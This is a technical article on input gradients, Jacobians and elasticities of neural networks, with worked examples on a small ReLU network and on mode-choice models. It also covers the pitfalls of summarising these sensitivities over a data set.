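# Input-gradient elasticities of neural networks: measuring which inputs a network depends on, and whether the dependence is linear

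## What a trained network's derivatives say about its inputs

An input-gradient elasticity is the percentage by which one output of a neural network changes when one of its inputs rises by one per cent, calculated from the network's derivatives. Economists have long used elasticities to describe how demand responds to price. Researchers who fit neural networks to data use elasticities, and the derivatives themselves, to find out which inputs matter to the output, in which direction, and whether the response is linear.

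In linear regression, the prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, so an analyst can read each input's effect directly from its coefficient. Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, pointed out that this coefficient is both a parameter of the model and the derivative of the prediction with respect to the input. A neural network has far more parameters than inputs, and no single parameter gives an input's effect, but the derivative still exists and a computer can calculate it exactly.

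### A fixed function and its table of slopes

A feed-forward neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the result. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights and biases are fixed, and the network is a mathematical function from input numbers to output numbers.

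*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022), which presents a software package for this kind of analysis, defines the sensitivity of output k to input i as the derivative ∂yₖ/∂xᵢ at one data point. The input gradient is the set of derivatives of one output with respect to every input, at one input point and with the weights fixed. The Jacobian is a table of the input gradients of all the outputs, with a row for each output and a column for each input. (*NeuralSens* swaps the rows and columns, which matters when reading the software's output.) A network with five inputs and three outputs has fifteen entries in its Jacobian, and their values generally change from one input point to another.

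*Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models* (Martinez-Garcia, Cyriac and colleagues, 2017) describes the Jacobian as a local linear approximation of a nonlinear system. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the inputs gives approximately the change in the outputs. How small the input change must be depends on the network, as the example below shows.

### A network small enough to work by hand

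Take two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, with weights picked only to keep the arithmetic easy:

- first hidden sum: a₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1
- second hidden sum: a₂ = 3x₁ − x₂ − 4
- hidden values: h₁ = ReLU(a₁), h₂ = ReLU(a₂)
- output: y = h₁ − 0.5h₂

The forward pass at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 gives a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1. Both are positive, so the ReLUs don't change them, and y = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

The backward pass starts at the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time. The derivative of y is 1 with respect to h₁ and −0.5 with respect to h₂. Both ReLUs have a slope of 1 here because both sums are positive, so the derivatives with respect to a₁ and a₂ are also 1 and −0.5.

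Training needs derivatives with respect to the weights. The weight between x₁ and the first hidden unit multiplies x₁, which is 2, so a small increase in that weight raises a₁ by twice as much. The last factor in the chain is therefore the value of the input:

| Weight | Derivative of y at the hidden sum | Last factor (input value) | Derivative of y with respect to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to first hidden unit | 1 | 2 | 2 |
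| x₂ to first hidden unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ to second hidden unit | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| x₂ to second hidden unit | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The input derivatives use the same factors down to the hidden sums, but the last factor is now the rate at which each hidden sum changes with the input, which is the weight. Since x₁ feeds both hidden units, its derivative is the sum over both paths, 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 3 = −0.5. For x₂, the derivative is 1 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 2.5. The input gradient at this point is (−0.5, 2.5), which is also the whole Jacobian because there is only one output.

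Elasticities use derivatives of the network's output, so the backward pass that computes them starts at the output. In training, it starts at the loss, a measure of the error. With half the squared error as the loss and a target of 2, every derivative above is multiplied by the output minus the target, 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. If the target were 2.5, every derivative of the loss would be zero, although the output would respond to the inputs exactly as before. *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Engelbrecht, 1999) calls the analysis of the loss objective-function sensitivity analysis and that of the output output sensitivity analysis.

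A finite difference gives the same derivative. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 and running the forward pass again gives a₁ = 3.01, a₂ = 1.03 and y = 2.495. The output fell by 0.005 for a step of 0.01, a ratio of −0.5, as calculated. Hechtlinger recommends this method for models whose derivatives can't be written down.

The gradient's prediction is inaccurate for a larger step. If x₁ is lowered from 2 to 1, the gradient predicts that y will rise to 3, but the forward pass gives 2. The second hidden unit switches off at x₁ = 5/3, and below that point the derivative with respect to x₁ is +1, so y rises to about 2.67 and then falls. The derivative does not exist at the switching point, where software libraries return a value by convention.

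### The same calculation in matrices, and what it costs

The first layer's weights form a matrix W₁ with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), and the output weights form a row W₂ = (1, −0.5). The slopes of the hidden activations, here both 1, form the diagonal of a matrix D₁. The Jacobian is then W₂D₁W₁ = (−0.5, 2.5). When the second hidden unit is off, its entry in D₁ is 0 and the Jacobian becomes (1, 2). The input point affects the Jacobian only through the slopes, since the weights are fixed.

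Extra layers lengthen the product. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, a control engineer's treatment of trained networks, writes the Jacobian of each layer as DW, slopes times weights, and multiplies the layers together with the last one on the left:

J = D_L W_L … D₂W₂ D₁W₁

One of Moon's examples has a single input, two hidden layers of two units each, and a smooth activation, whose slopes can be fractions rather than only 0 or 1. At an input of 0.5, the two units in the first layer have derivatives of 0.740 and −0.238 with respect to the input, and the two in the second layer have derivatives of 0.464 and 0.073. The output weights are 1.1 and −0.7, so the derivative of the output before its activation is 1.1 × 0.464 − 0.7 × 0.073, or about 0.46.

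The order of multiplication determines how much computation the derivatives take. When we start from the output, each step multiplies a single row by a matrix, which takes little computation, and one backward pass gives one output's derivatives with respect to all the inputs at once. A full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output. Nudging each input in turn takes one forward pass per input, plus one for the starting point. The difference is negligible on the hand-worked network, but an image classifier that takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so a single backward pass for one output replaces about 150,000 forward passes. With 1,000 classes, the full Jacobian takes 1,000 backward passes. These counts are for one input point. Pizarroso and colleagues warn that computing time grows with both the size of the network and the number of data points at which the analyst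 wants the derivatives.

### Scores and probabilities

A classifier has two kinds of output worth differentiating, scores and probabilities. With two classes, the network computes a score s and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The score is called the log-odds, or logit, because it equals ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. With several classes, the network computes a score for each, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The difference between two scores is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

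Suppose the output of the hand-worked network is a log-odds. A score of 2.5 then corresponds to a probability p of 0.924. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the score multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.070 here. The result is (−0.035, 0.175), with the ratio between the two inputs unchanged. At a score of 10, the factor would be about 0.00005. Because the choice of output can change a classifier's derivative by orders of magnitude, a reported derivative is incomplete unless the report names the output.

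With softmax even the ratios can change, because the probability of one class depends on the scores of all the others. The probabilities also always add up to 1, so their derivatives with respect to any input add up to zero. Summing the class probabilities to save backward passes therefore gives a gradient of zeros. The predicted label is no use either, because it is constant except where it jumps from one class to another. Its derivative is zero nearly everywhere, however much the classifier relies on its inputs.

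### What "depends on" can mean

People who say that a network depends on an input may mean any of three things, and the input gradient is much more informative about some of them than others.

One is whether the function changes with the input at all. Hechtlinger argues that if the derivative with respect to a variable is zero at every point of the input space, the variable has no influence on the model. This requires continuous outputs, not labels. Zero derivatives at some points, even a thousand, don't establish that an input has no effect. In the hand-worked network, for example, both hidden units are off at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, so the input gradient there is (0, 0), yet the function uses both inputs. A single clearly non-zero derivative is enough to establish that an input has some effect.

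The derivative measures how fast the output changes with an input at a given point. Its value depends on the point. For x₁, it is −0.5 at (2, 1) but +1 at (1, 1). It also depends on the input's units. Recording a distance in metres instead of kilometres makes the derivative a thousand times smaller, even though the network's behaviour stays the same. This is the main reason for measuring changes in percentages instead.

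The third question is whether the training data contained the relation. Derivatives alone cannot answer this, since the hand-worked network has exact derivatives but never had any training data. Knowing that a network fits its training data well is not enough either. Suppose x₁ and x₂ were equal in every training example and the target was always twice their common value. The functions 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ would all fit those data perfectly, but their input gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Each gradient correctly describes its own function, but which function training produced would depend on the starting weights and the training method as well as the examples.

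### From target detection to pictures

Early users of these derivatives mostly wanted to find inputs they could discard. Small networks around 1990 were slow to train, and every unnecessary input made them bigger. Ruck (1990), in *Characterization of Multilayer Perceptrons and Their Application to Multisensor Automatic Target Detection*, looked for targets in infrared and range imagery. He measured an input's importance by summing the absolute derivatives of all the outputs with respect to it, at points spread across the observed range of each input. Pizarroso and colleagues list Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete (1994) among the researchers who used derivatives to identify irrelevant inputs, and they trace the partial-derivatives method to work that includes a 1995 paper by Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek. Ecologists adopted the method to explain their models, and Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared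 it with six others in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*.

The main alternative to using derivatives is to judge an input by the size of the weights leading out of it. The survey *Feature Saliency Measures* contrasts the two approaches, which disagree on the hand-worked network. The weights leaving x₁ are 1 and 3, and those leaving x₂ are 2 and −1, so x₁ ranks higher by weight size. At (2, 1), though, the output responds five times as strongly to x₂. Weight size ignores the later part of the network, where the two routes from x₁ partly cancel and those from x₂ reinforce each other.

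The term "saliency map" also dates from this period, though its meaning later changed. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, trained a network on 64 brain scans, eight from each of eight people, to predict how often the person's eyes were jumping from point to point. They defined the saliency of a location in the scan as the change in the network's error after removing that location and retraining. Retraining for each of 34,863 locations was impractical, so they approximated the change by expanding the error function around the trained network. The largest cluster of salient locations was in the visual cortex, in agreement with other analyses of the same scans. Because their measure is based on error, computing it requires the correct answers, whereas computing an input gradient requires only the network and an input.

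Image classifiers brought the gradient version into wide use in the 2010s. Bau Lab's *Salience Maps* uses AlexNet, an image network that far outperformed its competitors, to explain the demand. AlexNet's computations were too long to follow, and its inputs were pixels, which mean little individually. A picture of the derivatives at least shows where in the image a small change would move the score. M2LInES's *Interpreting Neural Networks*, a tutorial from a climate-modelling project, describes the first derivative with respect to the inputs as the simplest way to make a saliency map, and cites Baehrens and colleagues (2010) and Simonyan and colleagues (2013) on the use of such maps. The machine-learning literature had little contact with the earlier work in engineering and ecology. Hechtlinger called the idea "seemingly trivial" in 2016 and reported finding no earlier use of it for interpretation,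 though engineers and ecologists had used it that way for more than twenty years.

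## Elasticity: sensitivity in percentage terms

The elasticity of an output y with respect to an input x is the derivative multiplied by the input and divided by the output:

E = (∂y/∂x) × (x/y)

At the point (2, 1), the hand-worked network has an output of 2.5 and an input gradient of (−0.5, 2.5). The elasticity is therefore −0.5 × 2/2.5 = −0.4 for x₁ and 2.5 × 1/2.5 = 1 for x₂. In a forward pass, raising x₁ by 1 per cent, from 2 to 2.02, lowers the output from 2.5 to 2.49, a fall of 0.4 per cent, which matches the elasticity for x₁.

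Units cancel in this formula because a change of unit that makes the derivative a thousand times smaller also makes the input a thousand times larger. *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (2018) applies elasticities to deep networks that predict how people travel. It calls them "standardized derivatives" and uses them to compare inputs such as travel cost and travel time.

When x and y are both positive, the elasticity is also the slope of the curve on a graph with logarithmic axes, E = d ln y / d ln x, because a small change in the logarithm of a variable is approximately equal to the proportional change in the variable. The function y = cxᵏ is a straight line on such a graph, and its elasticity is k everywhere. Most straight lines on ordinary axes have an elasticity that varies. For y = 10 + 3x, the slope is always 3, but the elasticity is 0.23 at x = 1 and 0.75 at x = 10.

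### Related measures

Several other measures start from the same derivative and are easy to confuse with elasticities. The table gives their values for the hand-worked network at (2, 1), assuming that the standard deviations of x₁ and x₂ in the data are 1 and 0.1.

| Measure | Formula | x₁ | x₂ | Unit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | ∂y/∂x | −0.5 | 2.5 | y per unit of x |
| Derivative per standard deviation | sd × ∂y/∂x | −0.5 | 0.25 | y per standard deviation of x |
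| Semi-elasticity | (∂y/∂x)/y | −0.2 | 1 | proportion of y per unit of x |
| Gradient-times-input | x × ∂y/∂x | −1 | 2.5 | y per proportional change in x |
| Elasticity | (∂y/∂x) × (x/y) | −0.4 | 1 | per cent of y per per cent of x |

Of the measures in the table, only the derivative per standard deviation ranks x₁ above x₂, because x₁ varies ten times as much in the data. An analyst who wants to know which input accounts for more of the variation in the predictions has reason to prefer this measure, but would need the elasticity to estimate the effect of a 1 per cent price rise.

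Gradient-times-input is common in work on explaining image classifiers. At a single input point, it ranks the inputs in the same order as the elasticity, because the elasticity divides every entry by the same output. Some economists also call this quantity a semi-elasticity, so readers should check which formula a writer means by that term.

An example from Glasgow's *Interpreting Discrete Choice Models* (2022) shows how differently the derivative and the elasticity are interpreted. Glasgow modelled whether women slept under an insecticide-treated bed net, and one input was the altitude of their home in thousands of metres. The average derivative was −0.063, a rate of −6.3 percentage points per 1,000 metres, though Glasgow warns that a derivative is unlikely to be accurate over so large a step. The average elasticity was −0.105, meaning that a 1 per cent increase in altitude was associated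 with about a 0.1 per cent decrease in the probability of using a net.

### Wong and Farooq's definition

Wong and Farooq (2019), in *A bi-partite generative model framework*, applied the economists' definition of elasticity to a neural network trained on smartphone location records of trips in Montréal. Their network is a restricted Boltzmann machine, which models how all the variables in a data set occur together. They used it to calculate the probability of each travel mode given the other facts about a trip. An appendix defines the elasticity of that probability and writes the probabilities as p = g(W⁽¹⁾h(W⁽⁰⁾x)), where x holds the inputs, W⁽⁰⁾ and W⁽¹⁾ are tables of weights, h is the activation of the hidden layer and g turns the results into probabilities.

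1. Run the trip's inputs through the network to get the hidden values and the probabilities.
2. Differentiate each probability with respect to each hidden value. This gives a table with a row for each mode and a column for each hidden unit.
3. Differentiate each hidden value with respect to each input. This gives a table with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input.
4. Multiply the two tables. The result is the Jacobian, with a row for each mode and a column for each input.
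5. Take the entry for the mode and input of interest, multiply it by the input and divide it by the mode's probability.

Wong and Farooq describe steps 2 to 4 as ordinary backpropagation with the final factor replaced, as in the hand-worked network. They also argue that the Jacobian can separate linear from non-linear dependence, a claim that doesn't follow from the definition.

The appendix first writes the elasticity as Jx/p, where J is the Jacobian, and then as a single partial derivative times x/p. Only the second form is the elasticity for one input. If Jx is read as a matrix product, it adds up the contributions of all the inputs, so Jx/p is the response to a 1 per cent rise in every input at once.

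The main text of their paper wrongly attributes the calculation to the "Jacobian determinant". A determinant is a single number, but each entry of the Jacobian has its own elasticity. Determinants also exist only for square tables, and their Jacobian has four rows, one per mode, and many more columns, since the inputs include the boroughs where trips start and end. Even with exactly four inputs, the determinant would always be zero, because the derivatives of the probabilities add up to zero in each column. The appendix correctly uses the individual entries.

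### Elasticities of choice probabilities

For a classifier with softmax outputs, the elasticity of a probability has a simple form in terms of the scores. Write sᵢ for the score of option i and pᵢ for its probability. Softmax gives ln pᵢ = sᵢ − ln(Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)). Differentiating with respect to an input x and multiplying by x gives

Eᵢ = x × (∂sᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂sⱼ/∂x)

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the derivatives of all the scores. An option's probability therefore increases with x when the derivative of its score exceeds this average, so its probability can fall even as its score rises.

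The logit model, the standard model of choice in transport economics, is the special case in which each score is a weighted sum of attributes. Economists call the score the option's utility. Suppose that xᵢ is an attribute of option i alone, such as its travel time, and enters that option's utility with coefficient β. All the other utilities then have a derivative of zero, and the formula reduces to two cases:

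- own elasticity, for option i itself: βxᵢ(1 − pᵢ)
- cross elasticity, for any other option: −βxᵢpᵢ

Koppelman and Bhat (2006), in *Self Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling*, reach the same results from the derivatives, which are βpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for the option itself and −βpᵢpⱼ for another option j. They call the own elasticity "direct", as does Bierlaire in *Forecasting*. The first derivative is largest when the option's probability is one half and shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. The own elasticity is instead largest for options that almost nobody chooses, because a small absolute change is then a large percentage of the probability.

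The cross elasticity is the same for every other option. If buses become slower, the probabilities of driving alone and sharing a car rise by the same percentage, even if most bus passengers would switch to sharing a car. Koppelman and Bhat trace this to a property of the logit model called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on any third option. A neural network need not have this property. If it computes each option's score from the attributes of all the options, the general formula applies and the cross elasticities can differ.

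Some inputs describe the person or the trip and affect several scores at once. Koppelman and Bhat show that the elasticity for income is income times the difference between the option's income coefficient and the probability-weighted average coefficient. (They write that the derivatives across options add up to one, but their formula gives a total of zero.) Trip distance works the same way in Wong and Farooq's model. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the probability-weighted elasticities for such an input add up to zero for each trip. The elasticities therefore can't all be negative for a single trip, though their averages over many trips can be negative for every mode, as Wong and Farooq found.

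### A commuter with three ways to work

Koppelman and Bhat describe a commuter who can drive alone, share a ride or take public transport. In their model, each minute of travel time lowers an option's utility by 0.045, and each dollar of cost lowers it by 0.4. The public transport trip takes 55 minutes and costs $1.25, and the model gives it a 0.121 probability of being chosen.

The own elasticity with respect to its travel time is −0.045 × 55 × (1 − 0.121) = −2.18, and the cross elasticity of each of the other two options is 0.045 × 55 × 0.121 = 0.30. The own elasticity with respect to the fare is −0.4 × 1.25 × (1 − 0.121) = −0.44, so a 1% change in travel time affects this commuter's choice about five times as much as a 1% change in the fare.

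These figures hold for very small changes. If the trip becomes 10 per cent longer, at 60.5 minutes, its utility falls by 0.2475. Recalculating all three probabilities gives the true effect:

| Option | Probability at 55 minutes | Probability at 60.5 minutes | Actual change | Ten times the point elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive alone | 0.731 | 0.751 | +2.7% | +3.0% |
| Shared ride | 0.148 | 0.152 | +2.7% | +3.0% |
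| Public transport | 0.121 | 0.097 | −19.8% | −21.8% |

The elasticity overstates the loss by two percentage points. For a trip 10 per cent shorter, it understates the gain, because the probability rises by 23.9 per cent.

An arc elasticity uses a finite change, and a point elasticity uses the derivative. Koppelman and Bhat note that an arc elasticity depends on which values are the base for the percentages. Here it is −1.98 with the starting values as the base, −2.72 with the final values, and −2.31 with the midpoints, which they describe as a compromise. Bierlaire considers arc elasticities more useful in practice. That makes sense for a planner considering a particular fare rise, and calculating one for a neural network takes only one more forward pass.

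The two kinds can differ much more in a network than in this smooth model. Lowering x₁ from 2 to 1 in the hand-worked network reduces the output by 20 per cent, although the point elasticity of −0.4 implies a rise of 20 per cent.

Even with a constant β, the elasticity changes with the attribute and the probability. *A Neural-embedded Choice Model* (2020), which uses the same definition for a different neural choice model, therefore plots the elasticity as a curve over a range of travel times.

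### Outputs that cross zero

Dividing by the output is safe when the output is a softmax probability, because softmax keeps it above zero. The elasticity can still mislead if the probability is tiny. If an option has a probability of 0.001 and an elasticity of −2.5, its probability falls by only 0.000025 when the input rises by 1 per cent.

Scores and regression outputs can pass through zero, where the elasticity is undefined, and it can be very large nearby. In the hand-worked network with x₂ = 0, the output is 0.005 at x₁ = 1.99 and −0.005 at x₁ = 2.01. The derivative with respect to x₁ is −0.5 at both points, but the elasticity changes from −199 to +201.

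The output's zero point may also be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, point out that changing the output layer's bias doesn't change the input gradient. It does change the elasticity. At (2, 1), adding 7.5 to the hand-worked network's output raises the output from 2.5 to 10 and cuts both elasticities to a quarter of their previous values. In a softmax classifier, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the elasticity of a score has no fixed meaning.

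For a classifier with two classes, the odds are a better choice. They equal e to the power of the log-odds, so their elasticity is x times the derivative of the log-odds, which is gradient-times-input. If the output of the hand-worked network is again taken to be a log-odds, a 1 per cent rise in x₂ at (2, 1) raises the odds by 2.5 per cent. It raises the probability of the favoured class, which is 0.924, by only 0.19 per cent and lowers the probability of the other class by 2.3 per cent.

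### Inputs that are zero, negative or yes/no

One per cent of zero is zero, so an input with the value zero has an elasticity of zero however strongly the network responds to changes in it. At (1.5, 0), the hand-worked network has an output of 0.25 and a derivative of 2.5 with respect to x₂. The elasticity for x₂ is zero, but raising x₂ to 0.1 doubles the output.

Increasing a negative input by 1 per cent makes it more negative, so a temperature of −5 °C becomes −5.05 °C. If the output is positive and increases with temperature, the elasticity is therefore negative. The logarithmic form is undefined for negative inputs, and Glasgow restricts it to positive ones. Using the absolute values of x and y in the formula gives the elasticity the same sign as the derivative, but doesn't solve the problem of zeros.

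Yes/no inputs cause a different problem. A network accepts any number, so software can compute a derivative at 0 or 1, but that derivative describes a small move towards values such as 0.99, which no example in the data has. If a network's log-odds are −1 + 2x, where x is 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", the elasticity of the probability is 0 at x = 0 and 0.54 at x = 1. Switching from "no" to "yes" raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73, an increase of 172 per cent, which a reader would not expect from either elasticity.

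Koppelman and Bhat recommend calculating the actual change in probability and converting it to an arc elasticity, but the result still depends on the coding. With midpoints as the base, the elasticity is 0.46 if the codes are 0 and 1, and 1.39 if they are 1 and 2. Glasgow advises reporting the difference between the two probabilities, which doesn't depend on the coding. In the bed-net example, exposure to a message about malaria raised a hypothetical woman's predicted probability from 0.763 to 0.795, a difference of 0.032 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.009 to 0.056.

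A categorical variable with more than two values usually enters a network as a row of zeros with a single 1, which is how Wong and Farooq coded trip purpose and location. Changing the category changes two inputs together, so no single derivative describes the change. Wong and Farooq entered the time of day as a sine and a cosine, which also can't move separately without leaving the set of possible times.

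### The position of zero

Changing an input's unit leaves its elasticity the same, but moving the zero point of its scale does not. Suppose a network's output is 100 at a temperature of 20 °C and rises by 2 for each degree. The elasticity is 2 × 20/100 = 0.4. In kelvin the same temperature is 293.15 and the derivative is still 2, so the elasticity is 5.86. In Fahrenheit it is 0.76. The network behaves identically in all three cases, but the elasticities differ because 1 per cent of the temperature is 0.2 degrees on the Celsius scale and 2.9 on the kelvin scale.

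Percentage changes are meaningful only for quantities whose zero means "none", such as prices, distances and durations. For calendar years, clock times, Celsius temperatures and most test scores, which have no such zero, the derivative per unit or per standard deviation is the safer measure.

Gradient-times-input has the same flaw, since it also multiplies by x. Kindermans and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* by adding a constant to an image classifier's inputs and adjusting its first-layer biases to cancel the shift. The original and adjusted networks had the same outputs and gradients, but gradient-times-input produced different explanations for them.

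If we add 10 to every value of x₂ in the hand-worked network, we can compensate by changing the hidden units' biases from −1 and −4 to −21 and +6. The point (2, 1) becomes (2, 11), where the hidden sums are still 3 and 1, and the output and its derivative with respect to x₂ are both still 2.5. But gradient-times-input for x₂ rises from 2.5 to 27.5, and the elasticity rises from 1 to 11.

### Standardised inputs

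Most people who train neural networks move the origin themselves, usually without thinking of it in those terms. They replace each input by z = (x − m)/s, where m is its mean in the training data and s its standard deviation. Software then returns derivatives with respect to z. By the chain rule, df/dz = s × df/dx, and so

z × df/dz = (x − m) × df/dx

If the standardized input z = (x − m)/s is used in the elasticity formula, the standard deviation s cancels, but the mean m is still subtracted, so the formula has x − m where it should have x.

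Suppose travel times in the commuter example have a mean of 40 minutes and a standard deviation of 15. At 55 minutes, z is 1 and the formula gives −0.59 instead of −2.18. It gives zero for a 40-minute trip and a positive number for shorter trips, which wrongly implies that travellers prefer slower buses. Averaging over a data set can make this worse, because positive and negative values partly cancel and leave a small number that looks plausible.

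The remedy is to multiply df/dz by x/s, with x in its original units, and then divide by the output. In the example this restores −2.18. The analyst should also convert a standardised output back to its original units before dividing by it, because a standardised prediction is close to zero for every average case. For a logarithmic input, the derivative with respect to ln x is already x times the derivative with respect to x, so it only needs to be divided by the output.

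Dividing an input by its standard deviation without subtracting the mean leaves its elasticity unchanged, because zero stays where it was. Wong and Farooq write that they normalised trip distance and trip time to unit variance. They don't say whether they also subtracted the mean, or in which units they applied their formula, and the size and sign of their distance elasticities depend on these details.

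### Networks whose elasticities must add up to one

In a ReLU network without biases, the elasticities of an output with respect to all the inputs add up to 1 wherever the output isn't zero, and training doesn't change this total.

The proof takes a few lines. Multiply every input by the same positive number c. Without biases, each sum in the first hidden layer also becomes c times as large, and ReLU(ca) = c × ReLU(a), so the hidden values do too. The same holds in every later layer, and therefore f(cx) = c × f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to c and then setting c = 1 gives

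x₁ ∂f/∂x₁ + x₂ ∂f/∂x₂ + … = f(x)

Dividing by f(x) turns each term on the left into an elasticity and the right-hand side into 1.

This is a case of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If multiplying all the inputs by c multiplies the output by c^k, for a fixed k, then the elasticities sum to k. Srinivas and Fleuret prove the ReLU result this way, and *Sobolev Independence Criterion* (2019) uses the theorem to treat a network's gradients much like the weights of a linear model. The ordinary derivative doesn't exist at the points where a ReLU switches on or off, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that the theorem extends to ReLU networks with a suitable definition of the derivative.

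Removing the biases from the hand-worked network leaves a₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and a₂ = 3x₁ − x₂. At (2, 1), the output is 1.5 and the elasticities are −0.67 and 1.67. At (1, 4), the second unit is off, the output is 9, and the elasticities are 0.11 and 0.89. Each pair adds up to 1, as it would with any other weights.

A sum of 1 is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a sensible relation, such as an economic law under which doubling every input doubles the output. The individual elasticities can still take almost any value. *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks* (2023) proves that ReLU networks without biases can approximate any continuous function that scales in this way. For two positive inputs, such functions include the larger of the two, with elasticities of 1 and 0; the square root of their product, with elasticities of one half each;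 and their absolute difference, with elasticities of 11 and −10 at (11, 10). With a single input, the elasticity is 1 regardless of the data.

The theorem can also make it faster to compute integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's output. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. This normally takes many gradient calculations. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) shows that after removing the biases, gradient-times-input gives the same answer as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, in a single forward and backward pass. The answers match because the gradient of a network without biases doesn't change along the line from zero to the input.

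Biases make the sum of the elasticities differ from 1 by an amount that can be calculated. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the output of a ReLU network equals gradient-times-input, summed over the inputs, plus each bias times the output's derivative with respect to that bias. In the original hand-worked network at (2, 1), the inputs contribute −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 and the biases contribute 1 × (−1) + (−0.5) × (−4) = 1, for a total output of 2.5. The elasticities therefore add up to 0.6, and the biases account for the remaining 0.4. Many image networks also store running averages for batch normalisation, a step that rescales values between layers. Srinivas and Fleuret count these averages as implicit biases, and in practical networks they often found them much larger than the explicit biases.

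The rule also fails for probabilities, even when it holds for the scores behind them. Summing the general softmax formula over all inputs gives the option's score minus the probability-weighted average score. This sum is positive for the highest-scoring option, so in a classifier without biases, scaling up every input by the same factor raises the probability of the current choice.

Standardising the inputs also changes the sum of the elasticities. If a network without biases takes mean-subtracted inputs z, the quantities z × (∂f/∂z)/f add up to 1, but the elasticities with respect to the original inputs generally don't.

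## Summarising sensitivities over a data set

A Jacobian contains a network's derivatives at one input point. To describe the whole network, an analyst calculates the derivatives at every point of a data set, usually the training data. A network with five inputs and one output has 50,000 derivatives over 10,000 data points, so the analyst condenses them into a few numbers. Different summaries can rank the inputs differently.

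The table shows the common summaries for two functions, x² and 2x, at the points x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The derivative of x² is 2x, which takes the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The derivative of 2x is 2 everywhere.

| Summary | Calculation | Question it answers | x² | 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean (average sensitivity) | Average the derivatives | How fast does the average output change if the input rises by the same small amount at every point? | 0 | 2 |
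| Mean absolute value | Drop the signs, then average | How steep is the response on average, in either direction? | 2.4 | 2 |
| Root mean square | Square, average, take the square root | How steep is it, with extra weight on the steepest points? | 2.83 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | Root mean square of the distances from the signed mean | How much does the slope vary from point to point? | 2.83 | 0 |
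| Quartiles | Sort, then read off the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up | What slopes are typical, and how far apart are they? | −2, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |

The same summaries work for elasticities. The squared root mean square equals the squared signed mean plus the squared standard deviation, so the root mean square can be calculated from the other two. Pizarroso and colleagues call the root mean square "mean squared sensitivity" in *NeuralSens*, so the names in software output are worth checking.

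### Derivatives that cancel

The signed mean for x² is zero because the negative slopes on the left cancel the positive slopes on the right. An analyst who looked only at this number might discard the one input that determines the output. The zero is still correct for the average output, which rises only from 2 to 2.0001 when x increases by 0.01 at all five data points.

These summaries depend on the data as well as the function. The derivative of x² has a signed mean of 4 over the points x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the hand-worked network, the derivatives with respect to x₁ at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Their signed mean is zero, but their mean absolute value is 0.67.

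Positive and negative slopes can cancel when they are averaged. Engineers met this problem in Morris's method, which estimates slopes by moving one input at a time through a large step. Campolongo and colleagues therefore switched to absolute values (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014, *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*).

Derivatives can also cancel between outputs. For a network with several outputs, *NeuralSens* averages the signed means over all of them. The derivatives of softmax probabilities add up to zero, so for these outputs the average is zero for every input.

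Quantiles are useful when a few values are extreme, which happens with elasticities where the output is close to zero. If 99 data points have an elasticity of 0.5 and one has −199, the mean is about −1.5 but the median is 0.5. A density plot, which is a smoothed histogram of all the values, shows more than any single number. If half of a group of commuters have a fare elasticity of −0.2 and the other half −2, the mean is −1.1, although no commuter has an elasticity near that value. The plot would show two separate peaks.

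### Whose elasticity counts for how much

Averaging elasticities requires a choice of weights. Suppose one traveller takes the bus with probability 0.9 and has a fare elasticity of −0.1, and another takes it with probability 0.01 and has an elasticity of −3. The unweighted mean elasticity is −1.55.

A bus company wants to know what happens to its total number of passengers. The expected number from these two travellers is 0.91. If both fares rise by 1 per cent, the regular passenger's probability falls by 0.0009 and the other traveller's by 0.0003. The total falls by 0.0012, or 0.13 per cent. In general, the elasticity of total demand is the average weighted by the probabilities:

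E_total = Σ pₙEₙ / Σ pₙ

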